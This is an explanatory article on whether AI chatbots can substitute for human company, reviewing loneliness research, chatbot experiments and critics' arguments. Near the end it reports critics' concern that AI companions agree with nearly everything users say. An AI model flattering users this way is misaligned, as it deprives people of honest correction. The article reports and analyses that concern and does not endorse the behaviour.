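# Can chatbots substitute for human company?

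## Social needs, loneliness and what would count as a substitute

AI chatbots are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. Most people use them for information or help with work, but a sizeable minority also talk to them for friendship, comfort or personal advice. Researchers and users disagree about whether these conversations can do what human company does. They disagree partly about the evidence, and partly because calling something a "substitute" can be a modest claim or a strong one and it is uncertain what people get from one another.

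### Loneliness and the need to belong

Psychologists use "loneliness" to mean the unpleasant feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants. The World Health Organization's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) defines it similarly and distinguishes it from social isolation, which is an objective lack of connections. Either can occur without the other, as with a contented hermit or a lonely student in a crowded hall of residence. WHO estimates that loneliness affects one person in six worldwide. Isolation, on which there is less data, may affect up to one in three older adults and one in four adolescents. A chatbot does not by itself make anyone less isolated, because it adds no person to their connections, so any direct benefit would have to be a reduction in loneliness.

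*The Need to Belong* (Baumeister and Leary, 1995) offers a much-cited theory of why the gap hurts. Drawing on a review of the psychological literature, it argues that people have a basic drive to form and keep at least a minimum number of lasting, positive relationships. To satisfy this drive, a person needs frequent, pleasant contact with a few others, within stable bonds in which each side cares about the other's welfare. Friendly encounters with a series of strangers don't meet both conditions, and neither does a loving bond with a brother abroad who never calls. Baumeister and Leary called this a need rather than a want because they expected going without it to harm health or adjustment, not just cause a passing low mood.

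They also proposed that the drive to form relationships should weaken once people have enough of them, and that a new relationship can "to some extent" replace a lost one. The main obstacle to replacement is time, because intimacy and shared experience build up slowly. They allowed for unusual cases, such as a young man with no family or close friends who finds belonging in a radical political movement.

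A chatbot easily meets some of the conditions in Baumeister and Leary's theory of the need to belong. It is available for pleasant conversation at any hour, and the conversations can continue for as long as the product exists. Mutual concern is harder, because it requires care in both directions, including reciprocity (giving as well as receiving disclosure, care and support) and the sense of mattering to someone who values what one gives. Baumeister and Leary wrote that the need can be directed toward any other human being. They did not consider software that appears concerned, so their theory does not settle whether a chatbot can meet the need.

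Relationship researchers have long measured perceived responsiveness, the belief that the people close to us understand and value our needs and support us in meeting them. In *Feeling heard*, Roos, Postmes and Koudenburg (2023) propose a more concrete concept that applies to a single conversation. In their account, feeling heard has five components. The speaker can say what they want to say, the listener gives attention, empathy and respect, and both share some common ground, a sense that "we understand each other". They developed an eight-item scale to measure it, using surveys of 194 Dutch and 1,000 American respondents.

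For Roos and colleagues, all of these components depend on how the speaker interprets the listener's behaviour. A person could therefore feel heard by a program that understands nothing, provided its replies give the right impression. Grohol (2026) goes further in a viewpoint article, *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, arguing that loneliness is less a lack of physical company than a lack of felt responsiveness, the experience of being unseen and unheard. If Grohol is right, a chatbot can address the main problem. On Baumeister and Leary's account, though, feeling heard is one ingredient of belonging, so a person could feel heard every evening and still lack a relationship in which anyone cares how they are.

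### Three claims in one word

A chatbot is a substitute in the weakest sense if a chat leaves a person less lonely, or in a better mood, right afterwards (momentary relief). It is a substitute in a stronger sense if regular use lowers loneliness and keeps it lower for weeks or months (lasting relief). It is a substitute in the strongest sense if someone who has it can do without human company.

Suppose a man whose wife has recently died talks to a chatbot every evening, at the hour when the two of them used to talk about their day. Every evening for three months, he rates his loneliness at 8 out of 10 before the chat and 5 after it. Each chat gives him momentary relief, and anyone who looked only at the ratings before and after each one would count about ninety successes. But the relief doesn't last, since he still starts each evening as lonely as he was in the first week.

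Even a drop from his starting figure to 6 would not show that he can do without people. His daughter phones on Sundays and a neighbour comes in for coffee, and the ratings don't show how he would fare if both stopped. Finding that out would require observing people who have a chatbot and hardly anyone else over a long period. An easier evening is worth having for its own sake, especially in grief, but it is poor evidence for anything beyond that evening.

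### Measuring loneliness and testing for change

Researchers usually measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale rather than a rating from 0 to 10. The scale dates from 1978 and has 20 statements in its full form. Respondents mark how often each one applies, from "never" (1 point) to "often" (4 points), and the researcher adds up the points. Typical statements are "I lack companionship" and "No one really knows me well". CLOSER's *UCLA Loneliness Scale*, a catalogue entry for British cohort studies, also lists "People are around me but not with me". Some versions include positive statements, such as "I am an outgoing person", which are scored in reverse.

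Large surveys use a shorter form with three questions about how often people feel they lack companionship, feel left out, and feel isolated from others. None of the questions contains the word "lonely", which some people are reluctant to apply to themselves. The UK's Office for National Statistics recommends also asking directly, "How often do you feel lonely?"

The two approaches can identify different people. *Single-item versus scale* (Chamberlain, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) compared them in 43,235 middle-aged and older Canadians. The direct question classed 24% as lonely and the three-item scale 23%, but 19% of respondents were lonely on one measure and not the other. Among widowed people, 857 were lonely only by the direct question and 464 only by the scale. A widower with an attentive family may say he is lonely even if he doesn't feel left out or isolated. The results of a study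 of chatbots for the bereaved could therefore depend on which questions it used. The totals can differ too. In older British data described in the Health Foundation's *The missing lonely*, indirect questions classed 13% of the population as lonely and the direct question 9%.

Chamberlain and colleagues note that there are more than 60 loneliness scales and no agreed best one. It is also uncertain whether the common ones measure the gap that defines loneliness. *Revisiting the cognitive and behavioral aspects of loneliness* relays the criticism that many items measure what merely accompanies or predicts loneliness. "I am an outgoing person" is a fair example, since shy people can have all the friends they want. Chatbots complicate measurement further, because someone who regards one as a companion can truthfully answer that they hardly ever lack companionship. Their score will then improve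 even if their relationships with other people have not changed.

The choice of measure has affected a prominent result. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, they found that people whose social use of chatbots increased later became lonelier. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected later.

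A study like this shows what tends to come before what, but it cannot easily rule out a hidden cause, such as a divorce that makes a person both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot. The bereaved man poses a similar problem, because if he is less lonely after a year, the reason may be the passing of time. To deal with this, researchers run randomized trials, in which they assign people by chance either to use a chatbot or to join a control group that does something else. This makes the groups alike on average at the start, and the researchers then compare them. What the control group does matters a great deal, because it is much easier for a chatbot to do better than nothing than to do as well as a friend. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews experiments with comparisons as different as watching YouTube, writing a journal and talking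 to a human stranger.

Because scales differ, researchers usually express an effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores vary on a scale. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or, in the control group, for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group. If scores follow a bell curve, a change of that size would move a person from the middle of the group to a point where 46% of the others are less lonely. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 SD small and one of 0.8 SD large. A small average effect can still matter when many people are involved, and it can include large changes in a few of them.

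### Companion apps and general-purpose assistants

This research covers both companion apps and general-purpose assistants. Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, are chatbots built for an ongoing personal relationship. General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are built for many tasks, though some people also use them for company. De Freitas describes companion apps as free of any particular task, designed to support a long-term bond, and empathetic, whereas assistants are neutral. Among companion apps, XiaoIce has over 660 million users, Character.AI has 28 million active users and Replika has 2.5 million.

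The history of such programs begins with ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum created at MIT in 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what a person typed and rephrasing the statement, often as a question. It did not understand meaning, but some users felt that it understood them, a reaction now known as the ELIZA effect. ALICE, in 1995, used the same method with about 41,000 templates. The Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy that needed regular feeding and attention, led people to care for a machine that could not converse. Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in 2014 and designed it mainly for long-term emotional connection. Replika followed in 2017 with a character that users could treat as a friend, mentor, sibling or romantic partner. Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, have since made open-ended conversation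 possible without scripts.

People seem to relate differently to companion apps and general-purpose chatbots. In a study that De Freitas summarises, Replika users felt closer to the app than to anyone in their lives except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users placed ChatGPT below every human relationship. The users may differ as much as the products do, since people who want a relationship are more likely to install an app that offers one.

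The boundary between companion apps and general-purpose assistants is loose in practice. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of American adults who use chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and only 8% had used Character.AI. Some had told their chatbot how to treat them (28%) or given it a name (19%). Findings about Replika users may therefore not hold for the much larger number of people who seek company from a general-purpose assistant.

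### How many people use chatbots for company

Estimates of how many people use AI for company vary with what the surveys count. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census, conducted before a trial. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Of those who had used AI in these ways, 68% used general-purpose assistants and 5% used products designed for companionship.

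For the United States, Elon University put the figure at 27% of adult internet users in May 2026, including anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement, by far the most common purpose. Only 20% of this group, or about one in twenty adult internet users, had turned to AI for companionship when lonely. But 38% of the same group agreed with the statement "I sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone", so a change of wording nearly doubles the number. On the narrower question of emotional support, Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that one in ten US adults use chatbots for it. Among adults under 30 it is one in five, according to the center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), which draws on the same survey.

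The figures for American teenagers differ even more. According to Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), most 13- to 17-year-olds have tried an AI companion and half use them regularly. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), based on a survey in autumn 2025, found that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Robb, a researcher on the Common Sense survey, defines an AI companion broadly enough to include chatting about one's interests and role-playing with fictional characters, and excludes only tools like homework helpers. About a third of teenagers in that survey reported using companions for social interaction, which included practising conversation as well as friendship, emotional support, role-play and romance.

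Counting messages instead of people makes social use look much smaller. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis by Chatterji and colleagues of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, in which relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. This is compatible with the surveys, because a woman who asks ChatGPT ten questions a day about her work and one a month about a quarrel with her sister counts as a social user in a survey, but almost none of her messages are social. Sorting messages by topic may also miss some of the company people are looking for. If a lonely man spends the evening discussing football with a chatbot, his messages would be classified under football, not relationships.

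## The case that chatbots can meet social needs

The argument that chatbots can meet social needs starts from the person using them, and its proponents do not usually claim that a chatbot cares about anyone. Loneliness and the sense of having been heard are both feelings. If a chatbot's replies reliably change those feelings, the person has had at least part of what they wanted from company, whatever produced the replies. De Freitas, who teaches marketing at Harvard Business School, holds a fairly strong version of this view. De Freitas told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that people have traditionally met their need to belong through bonds with other people, but that AI companions "can provide benefits characteristic of social bonds as well".

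The main evidence that chatbots can meet social needs comes from experiments that De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues describe in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). The research began with a business-school case study of Replika in 2022, when the company's investors told De Freitas that the app made its users less lonely. Before the experiments, De Freitas built a friendly chatbot, talked to it for 15 minutes a day and felt better afterwards.

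The team first examined App Store reviews. Of 14,440 reviews of Replika, 19.5% mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's reviews, and 89% of the Replika reviews that mentioned it were positive. Reviews are weak evidence, though, because people an app didn't help may delete it without writing a review.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

In April 2023 the team recruited 601 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and assigned them to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. One group exchanged text messages with "Jessie", a talkative and upbeat chatbot built on an OpenAI GPT-3 model. A second group messaged another participant. A third messaged the same chatbot but had been told it was a person. A fourth watched YouTube, and the fifth did nothing, without a phone or pet. Everyone answered the three-question UCLA scale before and after,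 scored here out of 100.

| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

Loneliness fell by about the same amount after a chat with the bot (0.25 SD) as after a chat with a person (0.24 SD). The fall after YouTube was small enough to be chance. Before using the chatbot, people predicted they would score 43.6 on a combined measure of feeling lonely and disconnected, but afterwards they reported 34.5. If people typically underestimate chatbots in this way, some who would benefit from one will never try it.

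The group who believed that the chatbot was a person matters most to the theory, because the technology was the same and only the belief differed. Loneliness fell by 0.30 SD in this group, not much more than among people who knew it was a machine. This suggests that most of the drop came from the conversation and little from believing the partner was human, but the researchers excluded the 63% of the group who saw through the deception, so the 32 who remained were not a random sample. They started out lonelier than those who knew they were talking to a machine, and they may have been the ones whose conversations happened to go best.

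The groups were small. The team excluded about half of its recruits for failing comprehension checks, most of them over a single confusing question, although the results held when it put those people back. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way on the difference between chatting with the bot and with a person. That is as large as the effect itself, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable advantage for either. The two appeared similar, but the experiment did not show that they were equal.

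The human benchmark was also low, because the partner was a stranger doing a paid task, whom the participant would never meet again. A chatbot could match such an encounter and still leave Baumeister and Leary's need to belong unmet. Even strangers may do better when the contact continues. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial in which students became less lonely if they texted a random fellow student but not if they talked to a chatbot.

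### A week of daily use

De Freitas and colleagues ran a longer experiment in April 2024. They used a newer model, GPT-4, and gave Jessie a memory for details from earlier conversations. One group talked to it for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after each chat, while a control group only rated theirs once a day. The researchers analysed the 314 chatbot users and 362 controls who completed all seven days.

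Loneliness fell after the chat on every day of the week, by an average of 5.9 points (0.20 SD). The drop was largest on the first day and similar in size on all the later days. People still felt better after talking to Jessie on day seven, which answers the doubt that the benefit in the first experiment might have come from novelty. That doubt was reasonable because people who used an earlier, less capable chatbot had found it more predictable and less enjoyable over time.

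However, the gap between the control group's loneliness scores and the chatbot users' scores after chatting did not widen over the week. Both groups became somewhat less lonely, and De Freitas and colleagues suggest that participants may have found the daily check-in itself caring.

The scores before each chat are a better guide to lasting relief, because a day had passed since the previous conversation. They averaged 36.6 over the week, including the first day, before anyone had used the chatbot. The control group scored 37.1 on day two, 35.0 on day three and 33.1 on day five. The chatbot users therefore seem to have started each conversation about as lonely as people who had no chatbot.

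The team now describes this result more cautiously. They wrote in the working paper that the companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, the version published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* (2026), reports "momentary reductions in loneliness after use", a description that fits the data better.

### Why the conversations help

In May 2024 the team compared three chatbots, all running on GPT-4, to find out what produces the relief. The first was Jessie. The second was an assistant that would help with any topic but had instructions to be formal and concise and to avoid anything personal. The third would help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. The analysis covered 1,381 people, who each used one chatbot for 15 minutes.

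Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and by 2.1 with the assistant, and did not fall with the third chatbot. Participants also rated how heard they felt, on items such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes", and how well the chatbot performed, for example in keeping track of the conversation. Jessie scored 71 out of 100 for feeling heard and the assistant scored 25. Their performance scores were much closer, at 82 and 69.

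The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one difference between groups goes along with another. Feeling heard accounted for about 6 of the 6.6 points by which Jessie outdid the assistant. It mattered more than twice as much as performance, both in this comparison and in the one between Jessie and the limited chatbot.

This supports the idea that people need to feel heard and that a machine can make them feel that way. It doesn't prove this, because participants rated feeling heard and loneliness in the same sitting, and someone who has just enjoyed a conversation may rate both more favorably. The assistant was also colder than the general-purpose assistants people use. Each of its messages was labeled as AI-generated, and the screen read "Processing your request, please wait" while it composed a reply. ChatGPT, which is usually friendly, might have come closer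 to Jessie.

People who are asked about loneliness before and after a chat might guess what the researchers hope to find, so the team ran a further experiment with 713 people and asked about loneliness only at the end. Those who had talked to Jessie scored 25.6 for loneliness, and those who had used the limited chatbot scored 36.9, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. The team also tested whether putting feelings into words, or being distracted from them, would work as well. According to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), an account of a seminar by De Freitas, chatting reduced loneliness more than writing a journal or watching YouTube did.

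The working paper's experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used GPT-3 and GPT-4 models. Newer models converse much better, so the results may understate how much relief a single conversation can now give. But the results give no reason to think the relief would now last longer.

More recent work connects chatbots to needs beyond feeling heard. ResponseSource's *AI companions reduce loneliness by fostering a sense of belonging and self-esteem* (2026) summarises one qualitative and four quantitative studies by Varqa Shamsi Bahar of Durham University and colleagues, with 1,447 people in Britain and the United States. Users who perceived their AI companion as attentive, non-judgmental and responsive, a perception the researchers call "synthetic mindfulness", reported a stronger sense of belonging and higher self-esteem. Both were associated with lower loneliness.

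If the companion caused these differences, it provided some of what Baumeister and Leary thought only relationships could. But these are associations, and the causation could also run the other way. A man who already feels valued by his friends may find it easier to see a chatbot as attentive.

### Empathy that does not tire

A second argument is that chatbots can supply empathy more reliably than people. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *In praise of empathic AI*, point out that empathy takes effort. People tire of it, avoid offering it to strangers, and give it more readily to members of their own ethnic or religious group. When the researchers tested ChatGPT with prompts modelled on classic psychology experiments, its sympathy did not decline over time or vary with a person's group, and it did not favour the people it sympathised with at others' expense. Ong, a psychologist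 at the University of Texas at Austin, similarly notes in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* (2026) that one can text an AI at two in the morning and it will stay for as long as one needs.

Inzlicht and colleagues ask how an AI's expressions of empathy affect the person who receives them, leaving aside whether the AI can really empathise. They suggest that people can feel cared for by something they know to be a simulation, much as viewers become attached to a character in a television series. They also cite evidence that people disclose more to a virtual agent because they worry less about being judged, and that disclosing to a chatbot feels as good as disclosing to a person. They conclude that AI empathy could relieve real suffering where human care is scarce.

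Many studies have compared the empathy of chatbots and people, usually by asking raters to judge written replies without knowing who or what wrote them. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025), a review in the *British Medical Bulletin*, covers 15 comparisons that used questions or messages from real patients. In 13 of them, raters judged a chatbot's replies more empathic than those of doctors, nurses or other staff, and in the other two they favored dermatologists' replies. When the studies with usable data were pooled, ChatGPT's replies scored 0.87 standard deviations higher for empathy, which means that a ChatGPT reply would seem more empathic than a human one about 73% of the time.

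The pattern extends beyond medicine. Raters in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) found GPT-4's replies more compassionate than those of volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) reports a similar result for replies to people who had suffered verbal harassment. The largest difference was in how far the replies pointed towards something the person could do, on which AI scored about one standard deviation higher than human experts.

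The people compared with chatbots were often at a disadvantage. The crisis volunteers had trained to help people by telephone, and only five of them supplied replies. In four of the medical studies, the questions came from Reddit, where strangers answer health questions for free. In one of these, raters found 45% of the chatbot's replies empathic and under 5% of the doctors'. Doctors answering there have little reason to write at length, and longer replies tend to seem kinder. When researchers in another study had ChatGPT keep its answers brief, its lead over surgical staff was no longer statistically significant.

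Length cannot fully explain why raters prefer AI responses. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) hired people with a background in psychology to answer 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Their replies averaged 234 words. Two of the three AI models wrote considerably shorter replies, and raters still preferred them.

Gueorguieva and colleagues found that the models' replies follow a formula. A typical reply restates what the person said, validates their feelings, and then gives advice and information. In their first study, about 90% of the AI replies and 61% of the human ones fit this pattern, with small variations. It is a good formula, and people in distress may not mind that others receive much the same reply.

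The replies also left out things that matter in company. In the first study the models rarely asked questions and never mentioned an experience of their own, whereas 17% of the hired writers and 68% of the Reddit users in a second study did. An AI has no such experiences, so it would have to invent them. Such a reply may be an excellent answer to a letter but not much like what a friend would say.

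A larger difficulty is that most of the raters were onlookers. In all 15 medical comparisons, someone other than the patient judged the reply. Inzlicht and colleagues acknowledge this and call for research on the people whom empathy is supposed to help. They also raise the possibility that people feel most cared for when someone has made an effort for them in particular, which would weaken their own case. A program with unlimited patience cannot show the effort that a friend shows by giving up an evening to listen. Most raters also did not know the source of the replies, and replies lose some of their appeal when people learn that an AI wrote them.

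### When the alternative is nobody

Many people have no one else to talk to, so comparisons of chatbots with doctors, friends or even strangers do not fit their situation. For example, a woman of 85 may have outlived her friends and no longer be able to manage the stairs from her flat. When she talks to a chatbot at night, it does not replace a conversation with a friend, because she would otherwise have talked to no one. The chatbot can be worse than human company and still help her, as long as it is better than silence.

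De Freitas and colleagues argue that chatbots can reach more lonely people than programmes that need people to run them. Those programmes can reach only a limited number, especially in remote areas or among people with limited mobility. Chatbots don't have this limit, and the basic version is often free. In a newspaper essay, De Freitas argues that society is not dealing well with loneliness, so it should keep an open mind about any tool that helps at all. Some users already speak as if they had no alternative. One told Cleverbot, a chatbot from 2008 that builds its replies from earlier users' messages, "I've never had a friend before I met you."

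The experiments are better evidence for this argument than for any claim that chatbots can replace friends. People who talked to the chatbot became less lonely, while those who sat alone for 15 minutes became lonelier. Sasin reports that lonelier participants also benefited more, but they had more room to improve, so some of that pattern would probably appear with any activity.

Still, De Freitas and colleagues studied online workers who were about 40 on average and whose loneliness scores mostly began in the 30s or low 40s out of 100. They did not specifically recruit people like the woman in the flat. They also compared the chatbot with sitting alone without any device, which is harsher than her real evenings, when she presumably has a television. YouTube lowered loneliness by 3.1 points and the chatbot by 6.8, so her gain from switching from television to a chatbot might be modest.

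For someone who has no company tonight, a chatbot that makes the evening easier is worth having. A local council deciding how to spend its money could also fund human contact. De Freitas and colleagues themselves cite a four-week programme in which trained callers telephoned people two to five times a week for about ten minutes, and the calls reduced loneliness. Callers cost more than software and cannot ring everyone, but whether people have anyone to talk to depends partly on what the council funds.

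Bahar, whose research is among the most favourable to AI companions, says they should complement human relationships and have a temporary role. That is sensible advice for someone who has just moved to a new city and will probably make friends there, but it does not help the woman in the flat, whose lack of company is likely to be permanent. She would need to know whether a chatbot still helps after months or years with hardly anyone else, and she cannot learn that from a week-long experiment with online workers.

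## The case that AI conversation leaves social needs unmet

Most critics of AI companionship accept that people often feel better after talking to a chatbot, but deny that this is enough. Relationships ordinarily meet several needs, such as mattering to someone, and a person might feel less lonely for an evening without meeting any of them. Critics support this with four main arguments, and a reader can accept one and reject the others.

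### What a person's care shows

The best known of the arguments comes from Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*. Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, treats empathy as a source of information about the person who gives it:

1. Empathy takes time and emotional effort. People have a limited supply of both, so they must choose whom to spend them on.
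2. Someone who receives empathy therefore has evidence that they matter to the giver, and that the giver will probably be there for them in future.
3. A reply costs an AI no time and no emotion, and anyone who typed the same message would get much the same reply.
4. So a reply from an AI is no evidence that the recipient matters to anyone.

Perry made the point about effort in 2023 and has since developed the point about the future. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that human empathy changes what people expect of a relationship, including how close and committed it will be, and that empathy loses some of this function when it takes little effort or is automated. In a conference talk, *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, Perry (2026) described experiments that varied how much effort the storyteller and the responder made. Perceived effort strongly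 predicted empathy, trust and support.

For example, suppose a woman starts a new job and guesses that one in five of her colleagues would help her if she were in serious trouble. Suppose also that 60% of the helpful colleagues would stay late to hear about her divorce, and 10% of the others. Out of 100 colleagues, 12 helpful ones and 8 others would stay, so if a colleague stays, the chance that he is one of the helpful ones rises from 20% to 60%. A chatbot would listen to anyone at any hour, so its listening gives her no reason to change any such estimate.

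Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, reply most directly, pointing out that Perry's examples are chatbots that respond warmly to everybody. They argue that a fairer test would be an algorithm tuned to one person, which treated that person as more important than anyone else and showed more empathy as the relationship deepened. They also doubt that it matters whether empathy takes effort. They cite a study in which people who learned to think of empathy as unlimited became more empathic and more likely to hug a member of another group. The people they hugged would hardly think the hug less genuine because the hugger believed empathy was unlimited.

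The hug is a weak counterexample because the hugger still had to decide to give it. The personalised algorithm is a better one, but a company could supply one to every customer, and each customer would know that theirs would have served whoever opened the account equally well. A mother doesn't choose her child from a list of candidates either, but her care is still informative because it predicts that she would give things up for her child, whereas an algorithm has nothing to give up.

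Perry's argument needs narrowing, though. A chatbot's reply tonight is an excellent predictor of a reply tomorrow, probably better than a busy friend's, but it doesn't predict help that requires a sacrifice, such as a lift to hospital at four in the morning. The argument also doesn't rule out other kinds of comfort. A poem by someone long dead can console a reader who doesn't imagine that the poet cared about them. Chatbots may console people in a similar way, since they learned their kind words from human writing, though the writers were addressing somebody else. Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, told the Association for Psychological Science that users get "a synthesis of human empathy".

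In *Your Chatbot “Friend” Is Only Pretending to Like You* (Nautilus), Perry also argues that a chatbot can take someone's perspective and express a wish to help, but cannot share their joy or pain. People rate the same kind of text as less empathic when they believe an AI wrote it, according to the review *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026). Tagesson and Stenseke reply that attitudes to AI can change. If attitudes did change, people might come to feel that they mattered to a chatbot, but on Perry's argument they would be mistaken.

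### Having someone to care for

People also want to be of use to others. The bonds that Baumeister and Leary described involve care in both directions, and someone who only receives care misses part of this. In the two-week trial in which students texted either a fellow student or a chatbot, only the fellow student could need anything in return. Caring for someone means trying to make things go better for them, so if nothing can go well or badly for a chatbot, looking after one cannot meet the need to give.

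*With Friends Like These* (Lott and Hasselberger, 2025) argues that a chatbot, like a car, has no "good of its own". Sand in the fuel line is bad for a car, and cyanide is bad for a camel. But what counts as good condition in a car depends on what people want cars for. A camel has a good of its own because it eats, drinks and keeps itself alive whether or not anyone has a use for camels. A man may love his car for its lines or its history and spend every weekend polishing it, but it would be strange for him to say he did it for the car's sake.

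The obvious objection is that some users do feel needed, so if that is what people want, these users have it. *Human-AI friendship* (Weijers and Munn, 2022) draws on what members of Replika groups on social media wrote about their companions. Some regularly check how their companion is feeling and try to support it, and some delight in helping it discover things, as a parent would with a child. A companion that expresses distress can make someone feel needed when nobody else seems to need them.

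Lott and Hasselberger answer with an imaginary program called Lamentbot, which portrays a character in despair so that therapists can practise responding. When the software works properly, the character is miserable. A virus that made the program repeat the word "fourteen" would be bad for the software but would not make anyone sadder. A user who comforts Lamentbot is therefore concerned about a character, much as a reader might be about Anna Karenina, and has not helped anybody.

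Whether that matters depends on whether people need to be useful or only to feel useful. Suppose a retired man packs food parcels every week for a charity that secretly throws them away. The work gives him a sense of purpose and may well do him good. But most people in his place would mind if they found out, which suggests that they wanted to feed someone and that the good feeling was a by-product.

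The weakest step in Lott and Hasselberger's argument is the inference that chatbots have no interests because others set their purpose. A machine that could suffer would have interests, whoever built it and for whatever reason. The argument therefore seems to need the further assumption that chatbots feel nothing. Many people would accept that assumption about existing systems, to which Lott and Hasselberger restrict their argument, but the comparison with cars does not prove it.

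### Taking turns at risk

Friends usually become close gradually. One admits something embarrassing, the other responds kindly and admits something too, and each exchange makes it easier to confide something riskier. On this account, closeness requires both people to have something to lose. A chatbot has no secrets or reputation, so it cannot trust its user in return, however much the user reveals.

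In *Tool or Companion?*, Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) describe a "profound asymmetry" between user and chatbot. Only the user confides anything. Nothing the user reveals can move or endanger the program, and nobody can hold it to account for its answers. They note that people develop social skills by giving empathy as well as receiving it, and that a chatbot offers no such mutual learning. They also argue that the asymmetry gives users an illusion of safety, because it removes the constraints that normally regulate a bond between people. Users may still be taking a risk by confiding, because a company stores the conversation.

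Many people like the one-sidedness, however, because it makes them worry less about being judged. Therapy is also one-sided, since clients tell therapists far more than they hear back, and it still has value. Maurich Novelli and colleagues reply that a therapist's empathy is only one part of a relationship that also includes shared goals, professional accountability and clinical judgement. That explains why therapy can be good treatment, but the question here is about company. A better reply is that therapy is not meant to provide company, and even an excellent therapist does not replace friends.

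The disclosure argument is harder to apply to the Replika users who felt closer to the app than to anyone except a family member. Their experience shows that people can feel close even when only one side takes risks. A critic must therefore say that closeness also depends on what two people know about each other and have trusted each other with. *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”*, an article about medical care, makes a similar claim about recognition, which roughly means that two people acknowledge each other as persons. It treats recognition as more fundamental than empathy because honesty and respect for a patient's autonomy depend on it.

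### Loneliness as a signal

In *Against frictionless AI*, Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) accept that AI companions relieve loneliness and count this as real progress, but they worry about what that relief removes. Bloom and Inzlicht also co-wrote the 2024 article in praise of empathic AI.

In this view, loneliness is a biological signal, like hunger or pain, that a person's relationships need attention. Because it is unpleasant, it drives people to act, for example by contacting a friend they haven't seen for months, accepting an invitation they would normally decline, or becoming more willing to have a difficult conversation. An AI companion can ease the feeling without changing those relationships, and the person then has less reason to repair them. Zohar and colleagues add that friends' disagreements and inconvenient demands help us see our mistakes and give a friendship its shared history.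 AI companions that agree with nearly everything we say don't correct us in this way.

This argument may apply to too many other things. Television also takes people's minds off loneliness, and the philosopher Alexis Elder notes in a philosophy blog post about companion robots in nursing homes that a hot shower or a painkiller can relieve it (Elder, 2016). Zohar and colleagues consider the same objection to their wider argument about technology, using washing machines and spellcheckers as examples. They answer that a moderate amount of difficulty is good for people, and that AI removes useful difficulty as well as the pointless kind. In the case of company, the answer might be that a chatbot is more likely than a shower to stop a lonely person from looking for other people, because its conversation resembles what they are looking for.

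The objection that loneliness often fails as a signal to seek company is harder to answer. A man can be lonely for ten years and still not make a friend. Comparing loneliness with pain doesn't settle the matter, because a painkiller may let someone with a bad knee run on it and make it worse, or do the exercises that will mend it. Zohar and colleagues accept part of the objection. They say it would be cruel to deny AI companions to people isolated by circumstance, such as an 85-year-old widow with no family or friends. They are more concerned about adolescents, who are still learning how to form relationships.

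The relief must also be strong enough to change what people do. In the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, it seemed to have worn off by the next day, so it would not remove the signal for long. It could still do harm if it came every evening when the person might otherwise have phoned someone. The argument therefore depends on whether users actually contact people less.

### Whether the arguments are compatible

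If the arguments about cost, reciprocity and disclosure are right, AI comfort fails to provide something people need. The argument about loneliness as a signal holds only if that comfort works well enough that people stop looking for anything better. A critic who accepts all four arguments must therefore say which needs a chatbot meets and which it does not.

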